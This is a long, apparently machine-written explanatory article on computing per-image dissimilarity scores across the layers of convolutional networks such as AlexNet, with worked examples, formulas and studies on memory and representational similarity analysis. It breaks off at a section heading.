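# Layer-by-layer dissimilarity scores in convolutional networks: measuring how distinct each layer makes an image

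## How a convolutional network represents an image, and how two images are compared

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that passes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers. The numbers that a layer's units produce for an image are the image's activation pattern at that layer. A dissimilarity score measures how much this pattern differs, on average, from the patterns of other images at the same layer. An image can be unusual at one layer and ordinary at another. For example, a photograph of a dog under red light might stand out in the first layer, where colour matters a great deal, but have a pattern similar to those of other dog photographs near the end of the network. An image's scores from the first layer to the last form its layer profile.

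Koch, Akpan and Coutanche (2020), in *Image memorability is predicted by discriminability and similarity*, used such scores outside computer science, to choose the photographs for a memory experiment. Their network was AlexNet, which recurs throughout this literature. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. Convolutional networks led computer vision from 2012 to about 2020, but transformers, which have a different design, have since displaced them, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). AlexNet is now old, but it has only eight layers, few enough to follow one photograph through all of them.

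### One photograph, eight layers

A photograph of a dog standing on a wooden floor enters AlexNet as a grid of 227 × 227 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 154,587 numbers in all.

The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, in this layer 11 pixels wide, 11 high and three colours deep. The network lays the filter over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and a constant, and records the sum. Then it moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. The sums form a 55 × 55 grid, called the filter's feature map, with large values wherever the photograph resembles the filter. If the filter has a light band above a dark band, its map will have high values along the horizontal gaps between floorboards. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting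 them to reduce the network's classification errors.

Rectification then replaces every negative number in the map with zero, giving the rectified activation. Next, pooling shrinks the map. AlexNet keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, with neighbouring windows two steps apart, which reduces the grid from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27. If a gap between floorboards shifts by a pixel or two, the pooled map often stays almost unchanged.

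The second layer's filters run over the pooled maps from the first, so they can respond to combinations of edges and colours. The third, fourth and fifth layers each apply filters to the maps from the layer before in the same way. According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the filters are 5 × 5 in the second layer and 3 × 3 in the next three, and pooling follows only the first, second and fifth layers.

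The photograph has now been reduced to 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before it. These units no longer correspond to positions in the picture. The eighth layer has 1,000 units, one for each class, and a final step converts their values into probabilities. If the network classifies the photograph correctly, the highest probability is for a breed of dog.

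The table gives the size of each layer, based on the grid sizes in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). A unit here is one position in one feature map, or one neuron in a fully connected layer.

| Layer | Feature maps | Grid of each map | Numbers in the activation pattern | Widest patch of the image that can affect one unit (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
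| 1, convolutional | 96 | 55 × 55 | 290,400 | 11 × 11 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 27 × 27 | 186,624 | 51 × 51 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 99 × 99 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 | 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 131 × 131 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 | 13 × 13 | 43,264 | 163 × 163 |
| 6, fully connected | none | none | 4,096 | whole image |
| 7, fully connected | none | none | 4,096 | whole image |
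| 8, fully connected | none | none | 1,000 | whole image |

Implementations differ a little. The AlexNet in the lecture by Li and colleagues has 64 filters in its first layer, which makes the first activation pattern a third shorter.

The last column is the receptive field, the patch of the original image that can influence a unit. It grows with depth because a window *K* units wide, applied to units *s* pixels apart in the original image, adds (*K* − 1) × *s* pixels to its width. First-layer units have a field of 11 pixels and lie 4 pixels apart, so a pooling window three units wide brings the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. Pooling also doubles the spacing to 8 pixels, so the 5 × 5 filters of the second layer add 4 × 8 = 32, for a field of 51. After the last pooling step, the field is 195 pixels wide in an image 227 pixels wide. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic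 segmentation* (2013) also reports a 195-pixel field.

The region that matters in practice is a good deal smaller than these upper limits. Zhou and colleagues measured it by taking the images that activated each unit most, making about 5,000 copies of each image with a small random patch covering a different spot in each copy, and recording how much the activation changed. After the first pooling step the measured field was 17.9 pixels wide, close to the theoretical 19. After the second it was 36.7 against 67, and after the last it was 70.3 against 195. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives a theoretical reason to expect this gap. It shows that influence within the field approaches a bell curve, so pixels near the centre count for much more than those at the rim. A unit at the end of the convolutional layers could in principle depend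 on nearly the whole photograph of the dog, but it typically depends on a region about a third as wide, which may hold little more than the head.

### Low-level, mid-level and high-level features

A feature is any property of an image that a layer's activations might represent. Low-level features are edges and colours, such as the dark line between two floorboards. Mid-level features are textures and parts of shapes or surfaces, such as wood grain or a dog's leg. High-level features are objects, scenes and categories, such as a whole dog.

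The borders between low-, mid- and high-level features are conventional. When Zhou and colleagues asked online workers to describe what individual units respond to, they offered six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, and scenes. The first group matches low-level features, the next three mid-level, and the last two high-level. Object parts are hard to place, since a head is nearly an object in its own right.

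Most work with layer profiles assumes that deeper layers hold higher-level features. Koch and colleagues rely on this assumption when they treat AlexNet's first layer as a measure of low-level properties and its eighth as a measure of high-level ones. The architecture partly supports it. A first-layer unit depends on 11 × 11 pixels, so it cannot respond to a whole dog unless the dog is tiny, while later units combine the outputs of earlier ones over wider areas. Trained filters also fit the assumption, with oriented edges and opposed colours in the first layer and, in Li and colleagues' examples, eyes and letters in later layers.

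This reasoning limits what early layers can hold, but it constrains late layers much less, because nothing in the network's design forces a deep layer to discard colour or texture once it has information about objects. The link between depth and feature level is therefore an assumption for now, and the evidence on it comes later.

### Correlating two activation patterns

To compare two images at one layer, researchers write out both activation patterns as lists of equal length and correlate them. Call the patterns *x* and *y*, with *n* units each. The Pearson correlation is

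$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k-\bar{x})(y_k-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(y_k-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where *x̄* is the average activation across the units for the first image, and *ȳ* the same for the second. The numerator is large when the same units are above average for both images. The denominator rescales the result so that it always lies between −1 and 1.

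Suppose a layer has four units. One photograph of a dog produces the pattern (3, 0, 1, 0), a second dog produces (2, 0, 2, 0), and a motorcycle produces (0, 2, 1, 1). Each pattern has an average of 1. Subtracting it leaves (2, −1, 0, −1) for the first dog and (1, −1, 1, −1) for the second. The products of matching entries sum to 4, and dividing by √6 × √4 ≈ 4.90 gives a correlation of 0.82. The motorcycle's correlation is −0.87 with the first dog and −0.71 with the second.

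Doubling every activation in the first dog's pattern, to (6, 0, 2, 0), would leave all of its correlations unchanged. Correlation depends only on how activation varies from unit to unit, not on response magnitude, which is the length of the activation pattern as a vector.

Subtracting the correlation from 1 turns it into a dissimilarity. As Kriegeskorte (2009) explains in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, the result is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfectly opposed ones. The dissimilarities of all pairs of images at one layer go into a table, the dissimilarity matrix:

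| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.87 |
| Dog 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Motorcycle | 1.87 | 1.71 | 0 |

The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal is zero because each image matches itself. Another layer of the same network would give a different matrix for the same three images. Devereux, Clarke and Tyler (2018), in *Integrated deep visual and semantic attractor neural networks predict fMRI pattern-information*, describe an example from the output layer. A network that correctly labels a tangerine, a banana and a motorcycle activates a different label unit for each, so the tangerine is as far from the banana as from the motorcycle, even though the tangerine and banana are both fruit. A layer can therefore be high-level in the sense that it represents categories without placing images with related meanings close together.

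### From brain scans to a single score per image

The dissimilarity matrix came into wide use through neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain activity with computer models. A brain scan records activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue, a model produces activations in thousands of units, and nobody knows which volume should correspond to which unit. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) avoided the need for this correspondence by proposing to show the same images to a person and a model, compute a dissimilarity matrix for each, and compare the matrices. Both matrices have one row and one column per image, so a simple correlation between them measures how far the brain region and the model agree on which images are alike.

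Kriegeskorte traces the approach to similarity analyses in mathematical psychology, citing 1970 work by Shepard and Chipman, and notes that Laakso and Cottrell used it to compare the hidden units of neural networks in 2000. The method doesn't require brain data. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) list comparing stages of processing within a single model among its uses, and in a deep network the natural stages are the layers.

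Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, applied this method to an eight-layer network they had trained to recognise 683 categories of object. They gave it 118 new photographs of objects against natural backgrounds and computed a 118 × 118 matrix for every layer, covering 6,903 distinct pairs of images. They measured dissimilarity as one minus the Spearman correlation, which ranks the activations within each pattern before correlating them and so reduces the influence of a few very active units. They also recorded the brain activity of fifteen people viewing the same photographs. The matrices from early layers resembled those from the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins. Matrices from later layers also matched regions further forward. Devereux and colleagues used the same approach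 with AlexNet and 131 object images, computing one matrix for each of the first seven layers.

In all of this work, the unit of analysis is a pair of images, but studying why people remember one photograph and forget another requires a number for each photograph. That number is the dissimilarity score, the average of the entries in an image's row of the matrix, excluding the zero on the diagonal. It equals one minus the image's average correlation with the images in its comparison set, which are the images it is compared against. In the small example, the scores are about 1.02 for the first dog, 0.95 for the second and 1.79 for the motorcycle, so the motorcycle is the most distinct of the three at that layer.

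Averaging loses information. The first dog's score of 1.02 averages its dissimilarity to a very similar image and its dissimilarity to an almost opposite one, and an image moderately unlike both of its neighbours could have the same score. But averaging also reduces eight matrices to eight numbers per image, which can go straight into a statistical model of memory or judgement.

Researchers would like to use a layer profile partly to find where a network represents a given kind of feature. A feature is represented in a layer if its value can be read from that layer's activations. For example, if photographs with odd colours score high in the first two layers and near the average afterwards, this may suggest, but does not prove, that the early layers represent colour and the later ones do not.

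The other question is whether the model uses the feature, meaning that removing or altering it changes the model's output in the expected way. Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this directly with a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They deleted objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal least reduced the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. In the most reduced versions of bedroom photographs that the network still recognised, the bed remained in 87% and the window in 21%. For the dog on the wooden floor, the equivalent test would be to smooth away the texture of its fur and see whether the network still classifies the image as "dog".

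## Computing a dissimilarity score for each image at each layer

Computing layer profiles for a set of *n* images takes six steps, with steps 2 to 6 repeated at every layer of interest.

1. Run the images. Resize each one to the network's input size and pass it through the trained network. Dropout, a training technique that silences randomly chosen units, has to be off, or the same image will give a different pattern on every run.
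2. Extract and flatten the activations. Write all the numbers that the layer produces for an image as one long list. Any order will do if it is the same for every image. (Some researchers pool each map over positions first.)
3. Correlate all pairs. This gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different correlations, or 499,500 for a set of 1,000 images.
4. Apply the Fisher *z* transform. Replace each correlation *r* with *z* = artanh *r* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which stretches the scale near 1 and −1.
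5. Average each image's row of the table, leaving out the diagonal.
6. Convert to a dissimilarity. Turn the average *z* back into a correlation with the hyperbolic tangent, which undoes step 4, and subtract the result from 1.

If *r*<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between images *i* and *j* at a layer, the score of image *i* at that layer is

$$d_i = 1-\tanh\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{artanh}\, r_{ij}\right)$$

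Without the Fisher transform, this reduces to one minus the plain average:

$$d_i = 1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_{ij}$$

Koch and colleagues carried out the first five steps on 1,000 photographs of scenes, at AlexNet's layers 1, 3, 5 and 8, and used the average *z* itself as a measure of similarity. Skipping step 6 does no harm because the conversion changes the images' ranking only by reversing it, so that the least similar image is ranked as the most dissimilar.

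In brain recordings the diagonal can be informative, because two measurements of the same response differ and their correlation shows how reliable the data are. A network has no such noise, as *Sharpened Visual Memory Representations Are Reflected in Inferotemporal Cortex* notes of its own model, so its diagonal dissimilarities are always 0. Including that 0 in a plain average would multiply every score by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which keeps the ranking. With the Fisher transform, including the diagonal would make every score infinite, because the *z* of a correlation of 1 is infinite. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* shows by simulation that including the diagonal when comparing whole matrices can also produce convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* therefore omits the diagonal when it averages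 dissimilarities within and between groups of images at 15 layers.

### Four images by hand

Suppose a layer has four units and four images produce these patterns: A = (3, 2, 1, 0), B = (3, 1, 2, 0), C = (2, 3, 0, 1) and D = (0, 3, 1, 2). Each pattern contains the same four numbers in a different order, so each has a mean of 1.5 and squared deviations from that mean that sum to 5.

For A and B, the deviations are (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) and (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5). Their products sum to 4, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. The table gives the correlations for all six pairs without the Fisher transform.

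| | A | B | C | D | Average correlation | Dissimilarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | – | −0.267 | 1.267 |

D is the most distinct image at this layer.

Suppose a later layer also has four units and produces the same four patterns, but with those of A and D swapped and those of B and C swapped. Each pattern keeps its score, so A and D swap scores, as do B and C. Each image's scores at the two layers form its profile.

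| Image | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 1.267 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| C | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| D | 1.267 | 0.667 |

D behaves like the dog under red light, odd at the earlier layer and ordinary at the later one. A does the reverse.

Real profiles cross over like this surprisingly often. At each of four layers (1, 3, 5 and 8), Koch and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar and the 50 most discriminable photographs, with at most two from any one scene category. If two layers ranked the photographs independently, their lists of 50 would share about 5% of their entries. Layer 1's list of similar images shared no entries with the corresponding list at any later layer, and neither did its list of discriminable images. Of the most discriminable images at layer 5, 42% were among the most similar at layer 1. Layers 3 and 5 largely agreed with each other, sharing 46%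 of their similar images and 72% of their discriminable ones. At these extremes, layer 1 nearly reverses the order of the later layers, though the figures don't describe the rest of each ranking.

### What the Fisher transform does, and why duplicates break it

The transform barely changes small correlations and greatly enlarges those close to 1. A correlation of 0.1 stays at 0.100, while 0.5 becomes 0.549, 0.8 becomes 1.099 and 0.99 becomes 2.647.

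The usual reason for the Fisher transform is that sample correlations have a skewed distribution when the true value is high. They cannot exceed 1, so estimates from a limited sample cluster below 1, with a longer tail of lower values. *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* explains that the transform makes this distribution approximately normal, and describes transforming before averaging as the standard approach. However, Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, cite earlier findings that plain averages of correlations are biased towards zero and Fisher averages towards 1 or −1. They used a third method, from Olkin and Pratt, which reduces the bias.

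It is doubtful how much of this statistical argument applies to activation patterns, because it concerns repeated, noisy estimates of one underlying correlation. The entries in an image's row are correlations with different images. They really do differ, and the network adds no noise to them. Here the transform is mainly a choice to give close matches more weight. In the four-image example, A and C tie at 0.667 on the plain average. With the transform, A scores 0.573 and C scores 0.644, because B matches A more closely than any image matches C. B stays at 1.000 and D rises to 1.351. At a layer where nearly all correlations lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the scores with and without the transform will give almost the same ranking.

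Duplicate images cause a more serious problem. Two copies of one photograph correlate at exactly 1, so the formula divides by zero and *z* is infinite. A single duplicate among 1,000 images therefore gives both copies an infinite average and a score of 0, regardless of their other 998 correlations. Rounding can hide this problem because it often leaves the computed correlation slightly below 1, so *z* is finite. The largest double-precision number below 1 has a *z* of about 18.7, which adds as much to the average as 17 correlations of 0.8. Rounding can also push the correlation slightly above 1, where the transform has no real value. Capping correlations at, say, 0.999 keeps the average finite but makes the affected scores depend on an arbitrary cap.

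Duplicates are best removed first, and the correlations help to find them. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built *THINGS*, a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They passed candidate images through VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. At each of seven layers, they correlated all pairs of images of the same object concept, sorted the pairs from the highest correlation down, and inspected the top 1,500 by eye. They discarded exact duplicates, pictures of one object from several angles and pictures with identical backgrounds. At the first layer they checked, the last 100 of the 1,500 pairs led to no removals, which suggests that they had looked far enough down the list. Near-duplicates are worth checking for too, because their *z* values are large but finite and so raise no error message.

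### What the average measures

The plain average has a simple geometric meaning. Subtracting the average across units from each image's activation pattern, then dividing by the length of the resulting vector, gives a vector *u*<sub>i</sub> of length one. The correlation between two images is then the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries: *r*<sub>ij</sub> = *u*<sub>i</sub> · *u*<sub>j</sub>.

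Add up image *i*'s correlations with every image, itself included. Since *u*<sub>i</sub> appears in every term, it can come outside the sum:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{ij}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_i\cdot u_j = u_i\cdot\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j$$

An image's summed correlation is thus its dot product with the sum of all the patterns. The image's correlation with itself contributes 1, so subtracting 1 and dividing by *n* − 1 gives the average correlation with the others. Writing *m* for the mean of the standardised patterns, which is their sum divided by *n*, the score becomes

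$$d_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-u_i\cdot m\right)$$

This formula depends on the other images only through their mean. In the four-image example, the centred patterns sum to (2, 3, −2, −3) before division by their common length of √5. The dot product of this sum with A's centred pattern is 3 + 1.5 + 1 + 4.5 = 10. Dividing by 5 gives 2, subtracting A's self-correlation leaves 1, and dividing by 3 gives 0.333, which matches the table.

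Ranking images by dissimilarity score is the same as ranking them by their distance from the mean pattern *m*. The squared distance from *u*<sub>i</sub> to *m* is 1 + |*m*|² − 2*u*<sub>i</sub> · *m*, where |*m*| is the length of *m*, and only the last term varies between images.

Studies of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, have found the same result. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) define an item's "conformity" as its average cosine similarity to all other items in a set. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting each pattern's own average, so the same algebra applies. On about 5,000 photographs, conformity and similarity to the mean vector correlated at 0.9998. The correlation is slightly below 1 because they averaged the raw vectors, which gives more weight to images with larger response magnitudes, and because their proof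 assumes that all images lie at about the same distance from the mean. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) uses vectors of length one and reports a correlation of −1.000 between conformity and squared distance to a mean vector.

Among Levi and Gilboa's photographs, images with high conformity, which lie near the mean, showed common scenes that could be almost anywhere, while images with low conformity often showed a distinctive person or object. In a separate set of artistic renditions, the high-conformity sketches were simpler and cleaner, and the low-conformity ones often contained a lot of text. A low dissimilarity score may therefore mean that an image is typical, or only that there is little in it. These examples come from CLIP's final layer, however, and may not apply to AlexNet, since what counts as typical will differ from layer to layer.

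The identity also greatly reduces computation. The 26,107 images in THINGS form about 341 million pairs, but computing every image's plain-average score at a layer requires only one mean pattern and 26,107 dot products. The shortcut doesn't work with the Fisher transform, which has to act on each correlation separately.

A further consequence affects how to read a layer profile. Averaging the formula over all images gives a mean score of

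$$\bar d=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-|m|^2\right)$$

In the four-image example, |*m*|² is 0.325 and the mean score is 0.9. If mostly the same units are active for every image at some layer, the standardised patterns point in similar directions, *m* is long, and all the scores are low. An image whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 between two layers may therefore be ordinary at both, because the other images' scores may have risen too. It makes sense to compare layers by an image's rank within each layer, or by its distance from the layer's mean score in standard deviations. Koch and colleagues did both, selecting photographs by rank and, in some analyses, measuring similarity in standard deviations.

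### Subtracting the mean pattern first

Many neuroscientists subtract the mean pattern before computing correlations. Some measuring points in a brain scan respond strongly to every stimulus, which raises all the correlations, and the subtraction is meant to remove this shared component. Some studies of networks do this too. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* subtracts each unit's average response over all images, and divides by its standard deviation, before correlating views of an object.

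For dissimilarity scores, the subtraction removes the very thing that the score measures. Call what is left of each pattern its residual. The residuals of all images sum to zero, since that is what subtracting a mean does. If they also have equal length, dividing them all by that length gives unit vectors that still sum to zero. Every image's dot product with the sum is then 0, and its average correlation with the other images is

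$$\frac{0-1}{n-1}=-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

This is −0.333 for four images and about −0.001 for 1,000. Every image gets the same score, *n*/(*n* − 1), so the score does not distinguish between them.

The scores still vary somewhat, but only because real residuals differ in length, and this variation is hard to interpret. Subtracting the mean of the four centred patterns in the example and correlating again gives scores of 1.17 for A, 1.29 for B, 1.26 for C and 1.49 for D, which cluster around 1.33. The individual correlations change even more. B and C, which were uncorrelated, now correlate at −0.82, and the correlation between A and C falls from 0.6 to −0.23.

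Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) describe the same effects in brain imaging in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*. They simulated responses to faces and houses at 100 measuring points, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two patterns. After they subtracted the mean pattern, the correlation was −1, as it always is with two conditions. With more conditions, the subtraction can change which pairs are the most alike. They advise skipping it in most cases and working with the original data. Researchers who study individual pairs may have reasons to disagree, for instance when a component common to all images is much larger than everything else. For scores that average over the whole comparison set, the mean pattern should clearly stay in.

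### Average or nearest neighbour

An image could also count as distinct when no other image in the set is much like it. Its score would then be its dissimilarity to its nearest neighbour, which is one minus its highest correlation with any other image.

| Image | Average dissimilarity | Dissimilarity to nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.2 | B |
| B | 1.000 | 0.2 | A |
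| C | 0.667 | 0.4 | A |
| D | 1.267 | 0.6 | C |

Both measures rank D as the most distinct image, but they rank B and C differently. B ranks above C on the average because its strong opposition to D cancels its resemblance to A. The nearest-neighbour measure ranks C higher because no image in the set resembles C as closely as A resembles B.

The gap between the measures can be much wider in a large set. Suppose an image has a correlation of 0 with all 999 others, and one of those is replaced by a look-alike with a correlation of 0.9. The average dissimilarity falls only from 1 to 0.9991, while the nearest-neighbour dissimilarity falls from 1 to 0.1. The average is steadier because no single image can change it much, but that also means it barely reflects the look-alike. The nearest-neighbour score is sensitive to such a match, so it depends heavily on whether the set happens to include one.

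Dissimilarity to the nearest neighbour is the natural measure if people fail to recognise a photograph because they confuse it with one particular other. Average dissimilarity is better for judging whether a photograph is unusual in general.

Few studies directly compare the average with the maximum. In *Unpacking similarity effects in visual memory search*, Shang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) had people memorise between one and eight objects and then decide whether a new picture was one of them. They computed the picture's average and maximum similarity to the memorised objects at all eight layers of AlexNet, including the maximum because the most similar object might limit performance. They found no statistical difference between the two. This is somewhat reassuring, but the average and maximum are identical with one memorised object, and they can't differ as much with eight as with 1,000.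 The result is therefore weak evidence about large comparison sets, for which it would be sensible to compute both.

### What one number per image leaves out

For a set of 1,000 images, the score reduces 499,500 pairwise correlations to 1,000 numbers, one per image. This discards, among other things, the information about which images resemble each other. In the four-image example, A and C have the same score and a correlation of 0.6, but two images with the same score could also be strongly negatively correlated.

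Some experiments need the correlations between particular pairs of images, which can't be recovered from the images' individual dissimilarity scores. In *What Makes a Face Look Like a Hat*, Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2024) built triplets from a reference image and two alternatives, and asked people which alternative looked more like the reference. To choose the images, they subtracted the reference's correlation with one alternative from its correlation with the other, at both an early and a late layer of VGG-16.

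The scores also don't show whether images of the same category cluster together. For example, a set might consist of two dogs and two motorcycles. At one layer, the two dogs correlate at 0.9, as do the two motorcycles, and every dog–motorcycle correlation is 0. At another layer, all six correlations are 0.3. Every image scores 0.7 at both layers, even though only the first layer separates the categories.

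The same thing happens on a large scale in the THINGS photographs. Hebart and colleagues ran them through CORnet-S, a network whose layers are named after regions of the visual system, and compared how strongly images correlated within and between concepts. The average correlations were 0.39 within a concept and 0.34 between concepts at the earliest layer, and 0.51 and 0.04 at the final classification layer. For each image, they also took as many of its closest matches as there were other images of its concept, and calculated the proportion that showed that concept. This was 1.25% at the earliest layer and 37.29% at the last.

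Hardly any of this would show up in dissimilarity scores. The database has about 14 images per concept, so only about 13 of an image's 26,106 comparisons are with images of the same concept. The average score therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation between concepts, and it rises from about 0.66 at the earliest layer to about 0.96 at the last. The strong clustering at the last layer lowers the average by only about 0.0002. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that later layers make photographs more distinct from one another. That is true of most pairs, but two pictures of the same object become more similar.

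A small change to step 5 recovers some of what is lost. If the images have category labels, a researcher can report two averages for each row, one over images from the same category and one over all the others. Shang and colleagues made this kind of split with 1,020 pictures of animate and inanimate things, averaging within each of 60 narrower groups before comparing the groups. From AlexNet's second layer onwards, pairs of groups from the same broad category were reliably more similar than pairs from different broad categories.

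## Choosing the network, the layers and the distance measure

A dissimilarity score depends on the network, the layers recorded, whether the activation patterns preserve position, and the distance measure used to compare them. Each choice can change which photographs count as distinct.

### The network

AlexNet and VGG-16 are more than ten years old, but memory researchers still use them. In 2025, *Task-relevant representational spaces in human memory traces* used AlexNet, while *Hippocampal transformations occur along dimensions of memory interference* and *A compressed code for memory discrimination* used both networks. In 2026, Shang and colleagues used AlexNet, as did *Sleep strengthens successor representations of learned sequences in humans*. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* used AlexNet for one set of photographs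 and a residual network for another.

*Task-relevant representational spaces* uses AlexNet because earlier work had linked its representations to human brain activity and behaviour, and because its eight layers are easier to interpret than those of a deeper network. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2019), in *Skeletal descriptions of shape provide unique perceptual information for object recognition*, also chose it for its simplicity. Using AlexNet also makes it easier to compare new results with old ones.

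Newer networks require more decisions. ResNet-50, a residual network, groups most of its 50 layers into 16 blocks. A shortcut carries each block's input past its layers and adds it to their result. A layer inside a block holds only part of the signal, so it makes sense to record the blocks' outputs. Each output contains much of the one before, so the profile probably changes more gradually than AlexNet's. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) recorded the first rectified layer of ResNet-50 and nine of its 16 block outputs. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, they recorded nine of the 36 block outputs.

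CORnet-S has only a few blocks, so its profile is short. Muttenthaler and Hebart (2021) reported in *THINGSvision* that it had the best score at the time on Brain-Score, a set of tests of how closely networks match visual processing in the brain. But CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning activations pass through some blocks more than once. One block can produce several patterns for the same image, so researchers need to state which pass they used.

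A newer or more accurate network isn't necessarily a better model of human vision. Mehta and Bonner trained AlexNet-style networks to sort photographs into between 2 and 64 broad groups instead of the usual 1,000 classes. With eight groups, the dissimilarity matrices matched human similarity judgements better than those of the same architecture trained on 1,000 classes. They also matched better than those of every ready-made network in the comparison, some of which had been trained on far more data, though Mehta and Bonner did not test this second difference statistically. The training task can therefore matter a great deal, even when the architecture stays the same.

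Two networks with the same architecture and training task can also give different dissimilarity scores. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and computed each copy's dissimilarity matrices for 1,000 images. On average, two copies' matrices shared 62% of their variance at layer 6 and 84% at layer 7. In a smaller network, the shared variance fell to 44% at the last layer, but it was 88% when they averaged the patterns within each category before computing dissimilarities. The differences between copies were mostly in how they represented individual images within a category, rather than in how the categories related to one another.

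Each dissimilarity score is an average over many images, so it may be more stable than a single entry in the matrix, but Mehrer and colleagues did not test this. An analysis is worth repeating with a second set of trained weights, especially if the result depends on deep layers.

### The layers

AlexNet is small enough that researchers can score every layer, as Shang and colleagues and Cichy and colleagues did. But neighbouring layers often give similar results, and eight statistical tests need a stricter threshold than one. *Hippocampal transformations occur along dimensions of memory interference* recorded all five pooling layers of VGG-16 but analysed only the first, third and fifth, because the second and fourth closely resembled the first and third. *Task-relevant representational spaces in human memory traces* averaged AlexNet's convolutional layers into one matrix and its fully connected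 layers into another for some analyses.

Leaving out or merging layers can hide the differences between layers that a profile is meant to show. Hovhannisyan, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, used layers 3, 6 and 8 to represent early, middle and late processing. In the photographs of Koch and colleagues, however, the most extreme images ranked in almost the reverse order at layer 1 compared with layers 3 and 5. A profile that starts at layer 3 would miss that reversal, and averaging the five convolutional layers would obscure it. A study that has to use a subset of layers should include the first.

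Choosing a layer because it fits the data best makes the fit look better than it is. Mehta and Bonner avoided this by choosing the layer on one set of images and reporting results on another. Ayzenberg and Lourenco chose AlexNet's best layer using the same human judgements they were trying to explain. This favoured AlexNet, so the bias worked against their conclusion that a different model did better.

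A layer number alone doesn't show whether the activations were recorded before or after rectification. Suppose that before rectification, two images produce the patterns (2, −4, −1, 1) and (2, −1, −4, 1), which correlate at 0.57. Rectification turns both into (2, 0, 0, 1), so the correlation becomes 1. The next layer receives only the rectified numbers, which is a good reason to record those, as Mehta and Bonner did. In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) recorded activations before rectification, which preserves the information in negative values.

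Software libraries name each step of a layer separately, and Muttenthaler and Hebart call these steps modules. In the PyTorch library's AlexNet, the module features.10 is the fifth convolution and features.11 is the rectification that follows it. The rectification overwrites its input in memory, so a program that doesn't copy the output of features.10 straight away will save the rectified values by mistake. Using module names avoids confusion over layer numbers. *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, for instance, counts nine layers in AlexNet because it counts the input as one.

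The eighth layer is fully connected and has one score for each of the 1,000 training classes. An image is distinct at this layer if its combination of class scores is unusual, which depends heavily on what the classes are. More than 100 of them are dog breeds and hardly any are kinds of people, so the layer has far more units for telling dogs apart than for telling people apart.

The final conversion to probabilities usually pushes most of the 1,000 values close to 0, hiding much of the similarity between related classes. Researchers who include the last layer should therefore say whether they used the class scores or the probabilities. Mehta and Bonner left out the class scores, which is sensible in a study of visual features. Koch and colleagues used layer 8 as their high-level measure.

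### Flattening or pooling over positions

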